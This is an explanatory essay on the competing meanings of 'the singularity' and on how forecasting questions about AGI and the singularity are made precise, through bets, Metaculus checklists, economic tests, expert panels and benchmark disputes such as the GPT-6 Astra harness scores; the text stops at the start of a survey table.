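# Why it is hard to settle whether and when the singularity will happen, and how experts are asked about it

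## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, changes the world radically and very fast. People have argued about it since at least the 1950s. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

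Nearly seventy years later, experts still disagree about whether the singularity will happen, and when. They disagree partly about how hard it is to build machines that think, and how quickly anything would change if someone did. But much of the disagreement comes from the word itself. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that people have used the term inconsistently, and that researchers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) no longer use it much.

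### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest careful version is the statistician I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines. Good (1962) supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and with a small percentage more, one with that of a baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought science would develop explosively at that stage.

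The most quoted version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some quotations omit that condition.

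The early steps in Good's argument follow from the definition, but the last one needs a further assumption. A machine that can design a slightly better machine starts an explosion only if the next improvement is not much harder to find than the one before. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue for this assumption.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did the most to attach the word "singularity" to this idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. AI was one of four routes he described. In the others, large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, people might become so closely joined to their computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.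 He wrote that once such minds drive progress, it will be much faster, including progress in making still smarter minds.

Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that superhuman minds would run such simulations much faster still, and that existing models of the world would then stop being useful. He called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and expected that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

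Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, starts from trends instead. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes his "law of accelerating returns". An evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth also increases. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and a new one takes over. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, Kurzweil treats this trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable and close. He thinks people miss it because they assume that change will continue at the pace they have experienced most recently. The subtitle of his latest book on the subject,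 *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), is *When We Merge with AI*, whereas in Good's account the machines leave people behind.

Exponential growth is an awkward basis for the idea, because an exponential curve has no special date on it. It keeps doubling and never reaches infinity, so a date for the singularity has to come from somewhere else, such as a comparison with human brains. All three men gave dates (Good the twentieth century, Vinge 2005 to 2030, Kurzweil 2045).

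### Several claims under one name

In a comment on Vinge's idea for a 1998 collection of essays, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pulled the word apart into three claims:

- Verticality: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: minds appear that far exceed human ones.
- Unpredictability: nobody today can know what the world will be like afterwards.

Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but that it was unclear whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two turn out true and the third false, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

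Rapid progress and superintelligence could each occur without the other. Bostrom's example of speed without superintelligence was mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule. He expected it to make progress very fast by the standards of the time, but he would not have called the result a singularity, because designing complicated things would remain hard and take years. Sandberg gives a simple model of superintelligence without acceleration, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below. People are much better at noticing differences between minds near their own level than between minds well beneath it, so for a long time little seems to happen. Machine intelligence then crosses the narrow human range and overtakes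 everyone, while still rising at the same rate as before.

Three yes-or-no claims make eight possible futures. Almost everybody would use the word "singularity" if all three claims were true and not if all three were false, but its use is less settled for the other six futures.

Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had by then divided the term's meanings differently, into three. In the first, "transcension", people become more than human, by augmentation or by uploading (copying a mind into a computer), and turn into something unknowable. The second, the "prediction horizon", is close to Bostrom's unpredictability. In the third, the "inflexion point", progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow. Followers of Good expect the opposite, that change will speed up after the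 singularity. Sandberg thought transcension was the most dangerous of the three, because the idea is so overwhelming that it tends to end discussion and leave people feeling helpless.

Yudkowsky grouped both the beliefs and the believers into three "major schools", which LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, summarises as Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). He also argued that the schools conflict. Kurzweil extends his curves unchanged past the date when machines outthink people. If he is right to do so, Good was wrong to expect a sudden upswing at that date, and Vinge was wrong to deny that the world after it can be predicted at least in outline.

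By 2009, Sandberg had listed nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The right-hand column below shows whether each definition, read literally, requires superhuman minds, which is Vinge's test.

| Sense | What happens | Superhuman minds required? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | No |
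| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | No |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation appear, perhaps successors to humanity | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | No |
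| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | No |

So seven of the nine senses don't require what Vinge considered essential. Sandberg adds that writers also differ on whether the change is local (one system or small group takes off) or global, and whether "fast" means fast for a computer, for a human life or for history.

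### The same future, two answers

Two researchers can expect exactly the same future and still disagree about whether it includes a singularity. For example, both might expect that in 2045 machines will do nearly all scientific research and design their own successors, and world output will double every five years. They might also expect governments to still publish budgets and economists to forecast the following year about as well as they do now. The first researcher would call this a singularity because it fits Good's intelligence explosion, while the second would not, because they take the word to mean a point past which prediction fails. Anyone who counted them as one believer and one sceptic would mistake a difference over the word's definition for a disagreement about the future.

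Two people who both say the singularity will happen can also have very different futures in mind. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which takes years. After a soft takeoff, he said, people might still debate exactly when it began and ended.

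Leaders of AI companies already differ on whether the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", though he saw no single decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity is only in its "foothills". All three see the most advanced systems up close, and they may disagree only about what "singularity" means.

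### How fast is "extremely fast"?

Even the claim about speed hides two quite different ideas, and a little mathematics separates them. Let *X* stand for the stock of knowledge or technology. Sandberg discusses the growth equation

dX/dt = g · X^φ

where *g* sets the pace and the exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people to produce more. If φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same for ever. If φ is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the one before, and *X* becomes infinite on a definite date.

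If *X* = 1 today and *g* = 0.02 a year, then with φ = 1 knowledge reaches about 2.7 after fifty years. With φ = 2 it reaches 2 after twenty-five years, 5 after forty and 50 after forty-nine, and at year fifty the equation no longer gives a finite value. Only this kind of growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Economists mostly choose equations that rule out a singularity, because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, since a model can fit the present and the near future well and then stop applying as the date approaches, when some limit it left out takes over. Very few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress, and he complains that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume a singularity requires it. Vinge made the same point about his choice of word, noting that a singularity in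 mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost and that nothing there has to become infinite.

The equation also shows a condition that Good left out. His explosion needs φ to be above 1, or at least high enough that gains in ability outrun the rising difficulty of finding further gains. Sandberg describes a historical model with this property, by the economist Michael Kremer. In it, larger populations produce more inventions, and better technology feeds larger populations, so population grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is the φ = 2 case again. Actual population growth stopped following that curve in the 1970s. AI might restart the loop, since people can copy a program much faster than they can raise and educate a child. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if mental capital is copyable, but this conclusion is about models, and nobody has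 measured φ for machines that do research.

### If nothing can be known beyond it

The unpredictability sense causes forecasters the most trouble. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text on machine superintelligence, argues that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that human brains cannot predict what radically different and more powerful minds will create. The singularity in this sense is compared to a black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside.

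In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that this makes the singularity relative to the observer. If he found a way to meaningfully predict the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even with everything else in place, including accelerated change, feedback loops and an explosion of computing power. It is odd to put a date on an event whose occurrence depends on what someone can predict.

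Bostrom's 1998 comment took the objection further. The strong claim is that no one can know anything about the world after the singularity, which goes well beyond saying that people know little about it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not foresee the effect of anything they did. Bostrom thought some things were predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning should describe some of their behavior. The values of whoever built the first superintelligence would shape what came after, unless the builders made a serious mistake. These are bold guesses and some may well be wrong, but the strong claim is true only if no such guess is reasonable.

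A milder reading is still defensible. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that people can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond present human conception without being able to say what those ideas will be, so they can expect profound change without knowing the outcome. That is true, but expecting profound change is itself a prediction. By 2005 Vinge was claiming only that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is a matter of degree.

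A forecast of the singularity could give a date for the onset if the onset has its own definition, such as the arrival of the first machine that designs a better machine than its human designers could. On the milder reading, a forecast could also describe the years after the onset, with less confidence. Unpredictability is a poor marker of the event because the only way to confirm it would be to watch forecasts fail, and forecasts often fail for more ordinary reasons.

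### What forecasters ask about instead

People who collect forecasts therefore mostly ask about something narrower. Five targets come up again and again:

- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.
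- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every" is a much harder standard than "most".
- *Full automation of labour*, from the same surveys, is the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.
- An *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems, each round faster or larger than the last. It is a process and not a level of ability.
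- *Explosive economic growth* is growth in output whose rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling comes sooner.

Each of these is distinct from the singularity. AGI could arrive and then improve only slowly. An intelligence explosion could run for a while inside a few laboratories before most people noticed any difference. Two of Vinge's routes, closer links between people and computers and biological improvements to the brain, could lead to superhuman intelligence without AGI.

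The targets also differ from one another by more than their wording would suggest. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey the middle estimates for HLMI and for full automation of labour lay 69 years apart. Their explanation is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That does not quite fit, because the survey's definition concerns what machines *could* do, whether or not anyone uses them. (Language models did the primary drafting of this study, which comes from the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

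Sarma and colleagues usefully distinguish three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. In tax accountancy, for example, capability means that a system can handle any set of books as well as a good accountant does. Deployment comes when firms use the system, but first they have to buy it, insure it, satisfy regulators and persuade their clients. Transformation comes later still, when wages, training and perhaps the tax code have changed because the work no longer needs people.

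The gaps between the stages could be months or decades, and people disagree about how long they will be at least as much as they disagree about the first stage. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but thinks adoption takes a generation may picture 2040 much as an AGI sceptic does. The singularity, as a period of radical change in the world, belongs to the third stage, but most of the questions experts answer are about the first. An AGI forecast is therefore at best an estimate of when one precondition for the singularity might be met.

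People would still disagree if the definitions were clear. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions.

### Probabilities and medians

Experts usually answer these questions with probabilities, such as "a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2035". The number means that the forecaster expects about three in ten of all the claims to which she gives 30 per cent to come true, so she would not be proved wrong whether or not AGI arrived by 2035. A single outcome is strong evidence against a forecast only if the probability given was close to 0 or 100 per cent.

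A person's median forecast for an event is the year by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have happened. If she gives a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 80 per cent by 2100, her median is 2045. She is not predicting that the event will happen in that year, and she leaves a 20 per cent chance that it will not have happened by 2100. Someone who gives the event only a 40 per cent chance of ever happening has no median year.

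A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five experts answer 2030, 2035, 2050, 2110 and "never", the median is 2050. Researchers prefer medians partly because they can't calculate an ordinary average when one of the answers is "never". But the median would also be 2050 if all five experts had said 2050, so readers can't tell from a headline that reports only the year whether the experts agreed.

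## Can the question be made precise enough to have an answer?

A median forecast year is only useful if the forecasters were all predicting the same event. Decision analysts test whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, including every measurement anyone will ever take, but who won't make judgements or guess what the questioner meant. The question is clear if she could answer it straight away, without asking for clarification.

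This clairvoyance test (or clarity test) comes from Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis" in 1964, according to *The Clarity Test* by the consulting firm SDG. M. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion recommend the test in their textbook *Uncertainty* (1990) to anyone who collects probabilities from experts. "What will petrol cost in 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which grade, country and day are meant, and whether to include tax. A good question specifies all of that, as well as whose price figures count and what happens if nobody publishes them any more. These written rules are called the question's resolution criteria.

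"Will the singularity happen by 2045?" is too vague for the clairvoyant to answer. She can see everything that happens up to 2045, but she can't choose between Sandberg's nine senses of "singularity", several of which contain vague words such as "fast". "Happen" is also ambiguous, because the singularity is a period and the questioner might mean its beginning or its end. "By 2045" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

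### Four questions in place of one

The usual repair is to replace the vague question with proxy questions, which are precise and checkable but narrower.

For capability, "Will an AI system match people at most jobs?" is a more precise question than "Will machines be as intelligent as people?", but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people can still debate which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The question also needs a judge and a price limit, since a system that matches an accountant but costs a million dollars per tax return would not change much.

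Anyone who asks "Will AI build better AI without human work?" has to list the kinds of human work that would disqualify the result, because somebody will have paid for the electricity and probably somebody gave the order to begin.

Technical progress is the hardest to measure. The number of patents or scientific papers is a poor measure, because machines could write millions of them. It is safer to choose physical quantities now, such as the energy a battery holds per kilogram or the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, and leave out any that are already close to a physical limit.

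Statistics on economic growth already exist, so the main choice is the threshold. World output grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 15 per cent it would double in about five. A single year at 15 per cent might only be a recovery from a war or a pandemic, so the question should require several such years in a row and a new record level of output.

The four questions might then read as follows, each with a deadline of 31 December 2045:

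1. **Capability.** Will one AI system do a month's work in each of 100 office occupations, drawn by lot from an official list, at no more than the usual wage, and will clients who don't know who did the work rate it at least level with the median experienced worker's in 90 of them?
2. **Building a successor.** Will an AI system produce a new system that beats it in that trial, with no person writing code, choosing experiments or correcting errors between the order to begin and the finished product?
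3. **Technical progress.** Of ten physical measures listed today, will at least seven improve by a larger factor within some three-year period than they did from 2000 to 2025?
4. **Economic growth.** Will the World Bank report three consecutive years in which world output, adjusted for inflation, grew by at least 15 per cent and ended above every earlier peak?

A determined lawyer could still find holes in these, but the clairvoyant has far less to ask.

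Suppose that it is 2045 and AI systems passed the office trial in 2038. After a bad accident, governments agreed that human engineers must choose and check every training experiment, and the laboratories complied. AI systems have made chemistry and engineering much faster, so eight of the ten physical measures have improved more in three years than they once did in twenty-five. But people spend most of their extra income on housing, care and other things that remain scarce, and the world economy grows by 4 per cent a year.

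The answers are yes, no, yes and no. Followers of Good and of Kurzweil could still argue about whether to call this a singularity, but nobody has to settle that to judge who forecast the four answers well.

### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Some people have written questions like these with something at stake. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and with a computer and try to tell which is which. Turing did not say how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be, so Kapor and Kurzweil had to specify both.

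Under their rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer passes if it does both of these:

- It fools at least two of the three judges into calling it human.
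- Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The definitions carefully exclude human candidates who have enhanced their intelligence with machines, explicitly including external computers. By 2029 this could rule out anyone who relies on a chatbot to write, though it may have seemed pedantic in 2002.

However, each session must include at least three rounds of interviews and voting, and the general rules don't say whether the computer must pass one round, most of them or all. This could matter a lot, because even a computer that nobody could tell from a person would fail the ranking condition quite often by chance. It has to tie with or beat two candidates who seem exactly as human as it does.

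A committee of three has to fill such gaps. Its members are Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person, chosen by the other two, whose views fall between theirs. The main rules can also change if they prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

The precision has already been useful once. In 2014 people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), this test differed from the one in the $20,000 bet, and Kurzweil did not claim victory. He found the program lacking and expected a long period of similar dubious claims.

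### Metaculus and its checklists

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two much-cited questions about general AI, each with a checklist that a single system has to complete. The easier one, now known as the "weakly general AI" question, was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that follows Metaculus's result, reproduces an older wording of the harder question's criteria.

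| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | At least 90 per cent on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | At least 90 per cent on average, and 75 per cent in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
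| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | At least 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems right at the first answer |
| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions, using a robot body |

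In both cases the system has to be "unified", so that developers can't combine four separate programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example. A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. Under both sets of rules, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on any dispute.

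Several items on the checklist have aged badly, though each looks objective. The Loebner Prize was a poor choice of standard. Metaculus eventually resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The checklist only requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize, so it can still apply after the prize has ended, but somebody has to decide what such a test would have looked like.

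In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, argued that AI had met three of the four requirements on the easier checklist. According to *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, and said that only the Atari game was left. These results show how quickly AI had progressed, but they come from three different systems, and the rules require a single system to meet every requirement. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also nearly impossible for an outsider to check, since developers rarely publish what they trained on.

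### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for the singularity in economic statistics rather than in what machines can do. He defines it as the point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends mainly on how well computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour.

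Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, scarce labour holds output back however cheap computing becomes. If σ is above 1, firms can keep replacing workers with computers, and capital (machines, buildings and software) takes a growing share of all income. In the standard equation with constant elasticity,

capital income / labour income ∝ (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

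where *K* is the effective amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, quotes a typical simulation in which σ is 1.25 and technology makes information capital 10 per cent more effective every year. The exponent is then 0.2. If effective capital grows by 10 per cent a year and labour stays fixed, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises by about 2 per cent a year. Starting from a 30 per cent share, capital would reach about 45 per cent after 35 years. (The real simulation would move faster, because people also invest in more capital.) Growth in the economy speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes.

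The model gave Nordhaus six signs of an approaching singularity:

- Productivity grows faster and faster.
- Capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.
- The price of capital goods falls at an increasing rate.
- The stock of capital grows relative to output.
- Information technology makes up more and more of that stock.
- Wages grow faster, because each remaining worker has more capital to work with.

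Capital's share and the information share had been rising, but slowly. Hanson notes that the other four had the opposite sign from the one the model predicts; productivity growth, for instance, was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about his paper, summarises his conclusion as not before 2100.

These tests are much closer than a model Ferrari to what people care about, and anyone can run them again when new statistics come out. But they test for a gradual approach to the singularity. If a few laboratories developed very capable AI before most firms had bought any, the national accounts would hardly show it. Nordhaus's first version is from 2015, before large language models, so his negative result is better evidence about the economy he measured than about the economy of 2045.

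### Two ways for a proxy to fail

A proxy question can fail because someone meets its criterion when the event hasn't happened. The tasks on the Metaculus lists are all fairly short, so one system might complete the harder list and still be unable to run a three-month project. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of roughly this outcome at 76 per cent, but only a handful of people had traded, they used play money, and the market's author decides the result by his own feeling about what counts as AGI.

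The event can also happen without anyone meeting the criterion. AI might take over all office work while robots remain too clumsy to build the Ferrari. Or the best systems might fail every Turing test because their developers train them to refuse certain requests. A judge could ask for instructions to make a chemical weapon and recognise the machine by its refusal. The machine could pass if its developers removed this training, but they may never want to.

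A forecaster can put numbers on both failures. Let *C* be the criterion and *S* the singularity in whatever sense she has in mind. Then

P(S) = P(S | C) · P(C) + P(S | not C) · P(not C)

Suppose she gives the criterion a 60 per cent chance of being met by 2045. She thinks the singularity has a 50 per cent chance of happening by then if the criterion is met and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Her probability for the singularity is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34 per cent. The criterion is a useful proxy because the 50 and 10 per cent figures are far apart. If they were equal, learning whether the criterion had been met would not change her estimate for the singularity, however precise the criterion was.

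Criteria also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks (standard tests for comparing them) within two years of release, partly because developers optimise for them and test questions leak into training data. If a question about 2045 uses a benchmark from 2026, that benchmark will probably be trivial for AI systems long before the deadline.

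### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 raised many of these difficulties at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials.

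Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like puzzles without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

Both scores are genuine and come from the same model, but they were obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. The choice of harness affected the score far more than the level of reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, well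 above its best score on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between steps and summarised old material. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that set-ups built for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

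TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

A clairvoyant asked "Will an AI system score at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" would have had to ask which harness was meant. With the Provider Adapter, Astra met the criterion, but ARC Prize is still "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, using fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize had said from the start that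 a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the puzzles on the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully manage.

OpenAI's own definition, from its founding charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Puzzle scores are weak evidence of that, and EconoTimes, in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), points out that OpenAI published no Astra result for GDPval, a test built from real workplace tasks. Astra's results on other tests close to real work were mixed. Business Standard gives OpenAI's figures as 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. These results are hard to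 reconcile with outperforming people at most work, though the comparison is loose without human scores on the same tests.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI, and suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He has his own checklist of ten tasks, which he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on in 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

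People could agree on every one of these scores and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Brockman's remark is especially hard to assess because it is a forecast of what people will say in a few years.

### Letting a panel decide

One way to handle this is to let people judge when the time comes, instead of looking for a perfect criterion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, counts AGI as having arrived when most of its panel of AI experts says it has.

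A question settled by a panel's vote passes the clairvoyance test, even though it still depends on judgement, because a clairvoyant could foresee the vote without knowing what AGI is. The panel makes that judgement later, when it can see the actual systems. It would not withhold its verdict just because a system couldn't assemble a model Ferrari, or declare AGI just because a lucky choice of harness got a system through a test.

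But forecasters then have to predict the panel's verdict as well as the technology. Members may raise their standards as AI improves, or lower them if everyone around them starts using the word. Two forecasters could expect identical machines in 2040 and still give different probabilities because one expects a stricter panel. Whoever picks the members also has a lot of influence, which is why Kapor and Kurzweil each took a seat.

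OpenAI and Microsoft faced several versions of this problem, with far more money involved. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had long depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. That is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from an advertising system that isn't AGI, or build AGI and lose money on it.

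In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft switched to having a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel's interpretation of "AGI" could therefore have ended a large stream of payments to Microsoft.

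That arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which the payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to models and products lasts through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison and the news site The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are inferring this, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research rights. The panel might therefore remain in the contract, but the payments no longer depend on it.

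### Does a vague question still have an answer?

All these attempts trade some relevance for precision, or the reverse. The $100 billion threshold and the pronoun test are fairly precise, but their results could have nothing to do with what anyone means by AGI, let alone the singularity. Nordhaus's tests are more relevant, but only if the singularity comes the way his model assumes. A panel can keep the question relevant, but its decisions are somewhat harder to predict. Asking several proxy questions together, like the four above, therefore makes sense because they are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

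The original question still means something even before anyone has made it precise. Nobody can say exactly when dusk turns into night, but we can still tell that it is night at midnight and not at noon. Similarly, if AI research stalls next year and 2045 looks much like 2026, hardly anyone will say that there has been a singularity. If machines are instead redesigning themselves every week by 2045 and world output is doubling every month, few people will deny that one has happened. The invented 2045 with its two yeses and two noes lies between these cases.

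The vagueness matters more when borderline cases are more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to futures that are clearly a singularity, 50 per cent to futures that clearly aren't, and 30 per cent to borderline ones. Her probability of a singularity could then be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, depending on which borderline futures count as one. If she gave the borderline futures only 2 per cent, that choice would change her probability by at most 2 percentage points.

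Dates are harder to make precise, because a slow transition could last thirty years, and two people who expect exactly the same events could then give dates thirty years apart.

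## What dates do experts give in surveys, and how much depends on the wording?

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The experts' median date for a 50% chance of this was between 2040 and 2050.

The best-known series of surveys began in 2016, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led all four rounds. Her team asks people who recently published at leading AI venues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The venues were two conferences at first, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed between rounds, so readers can compare the answers.

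| Round | Answers received | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
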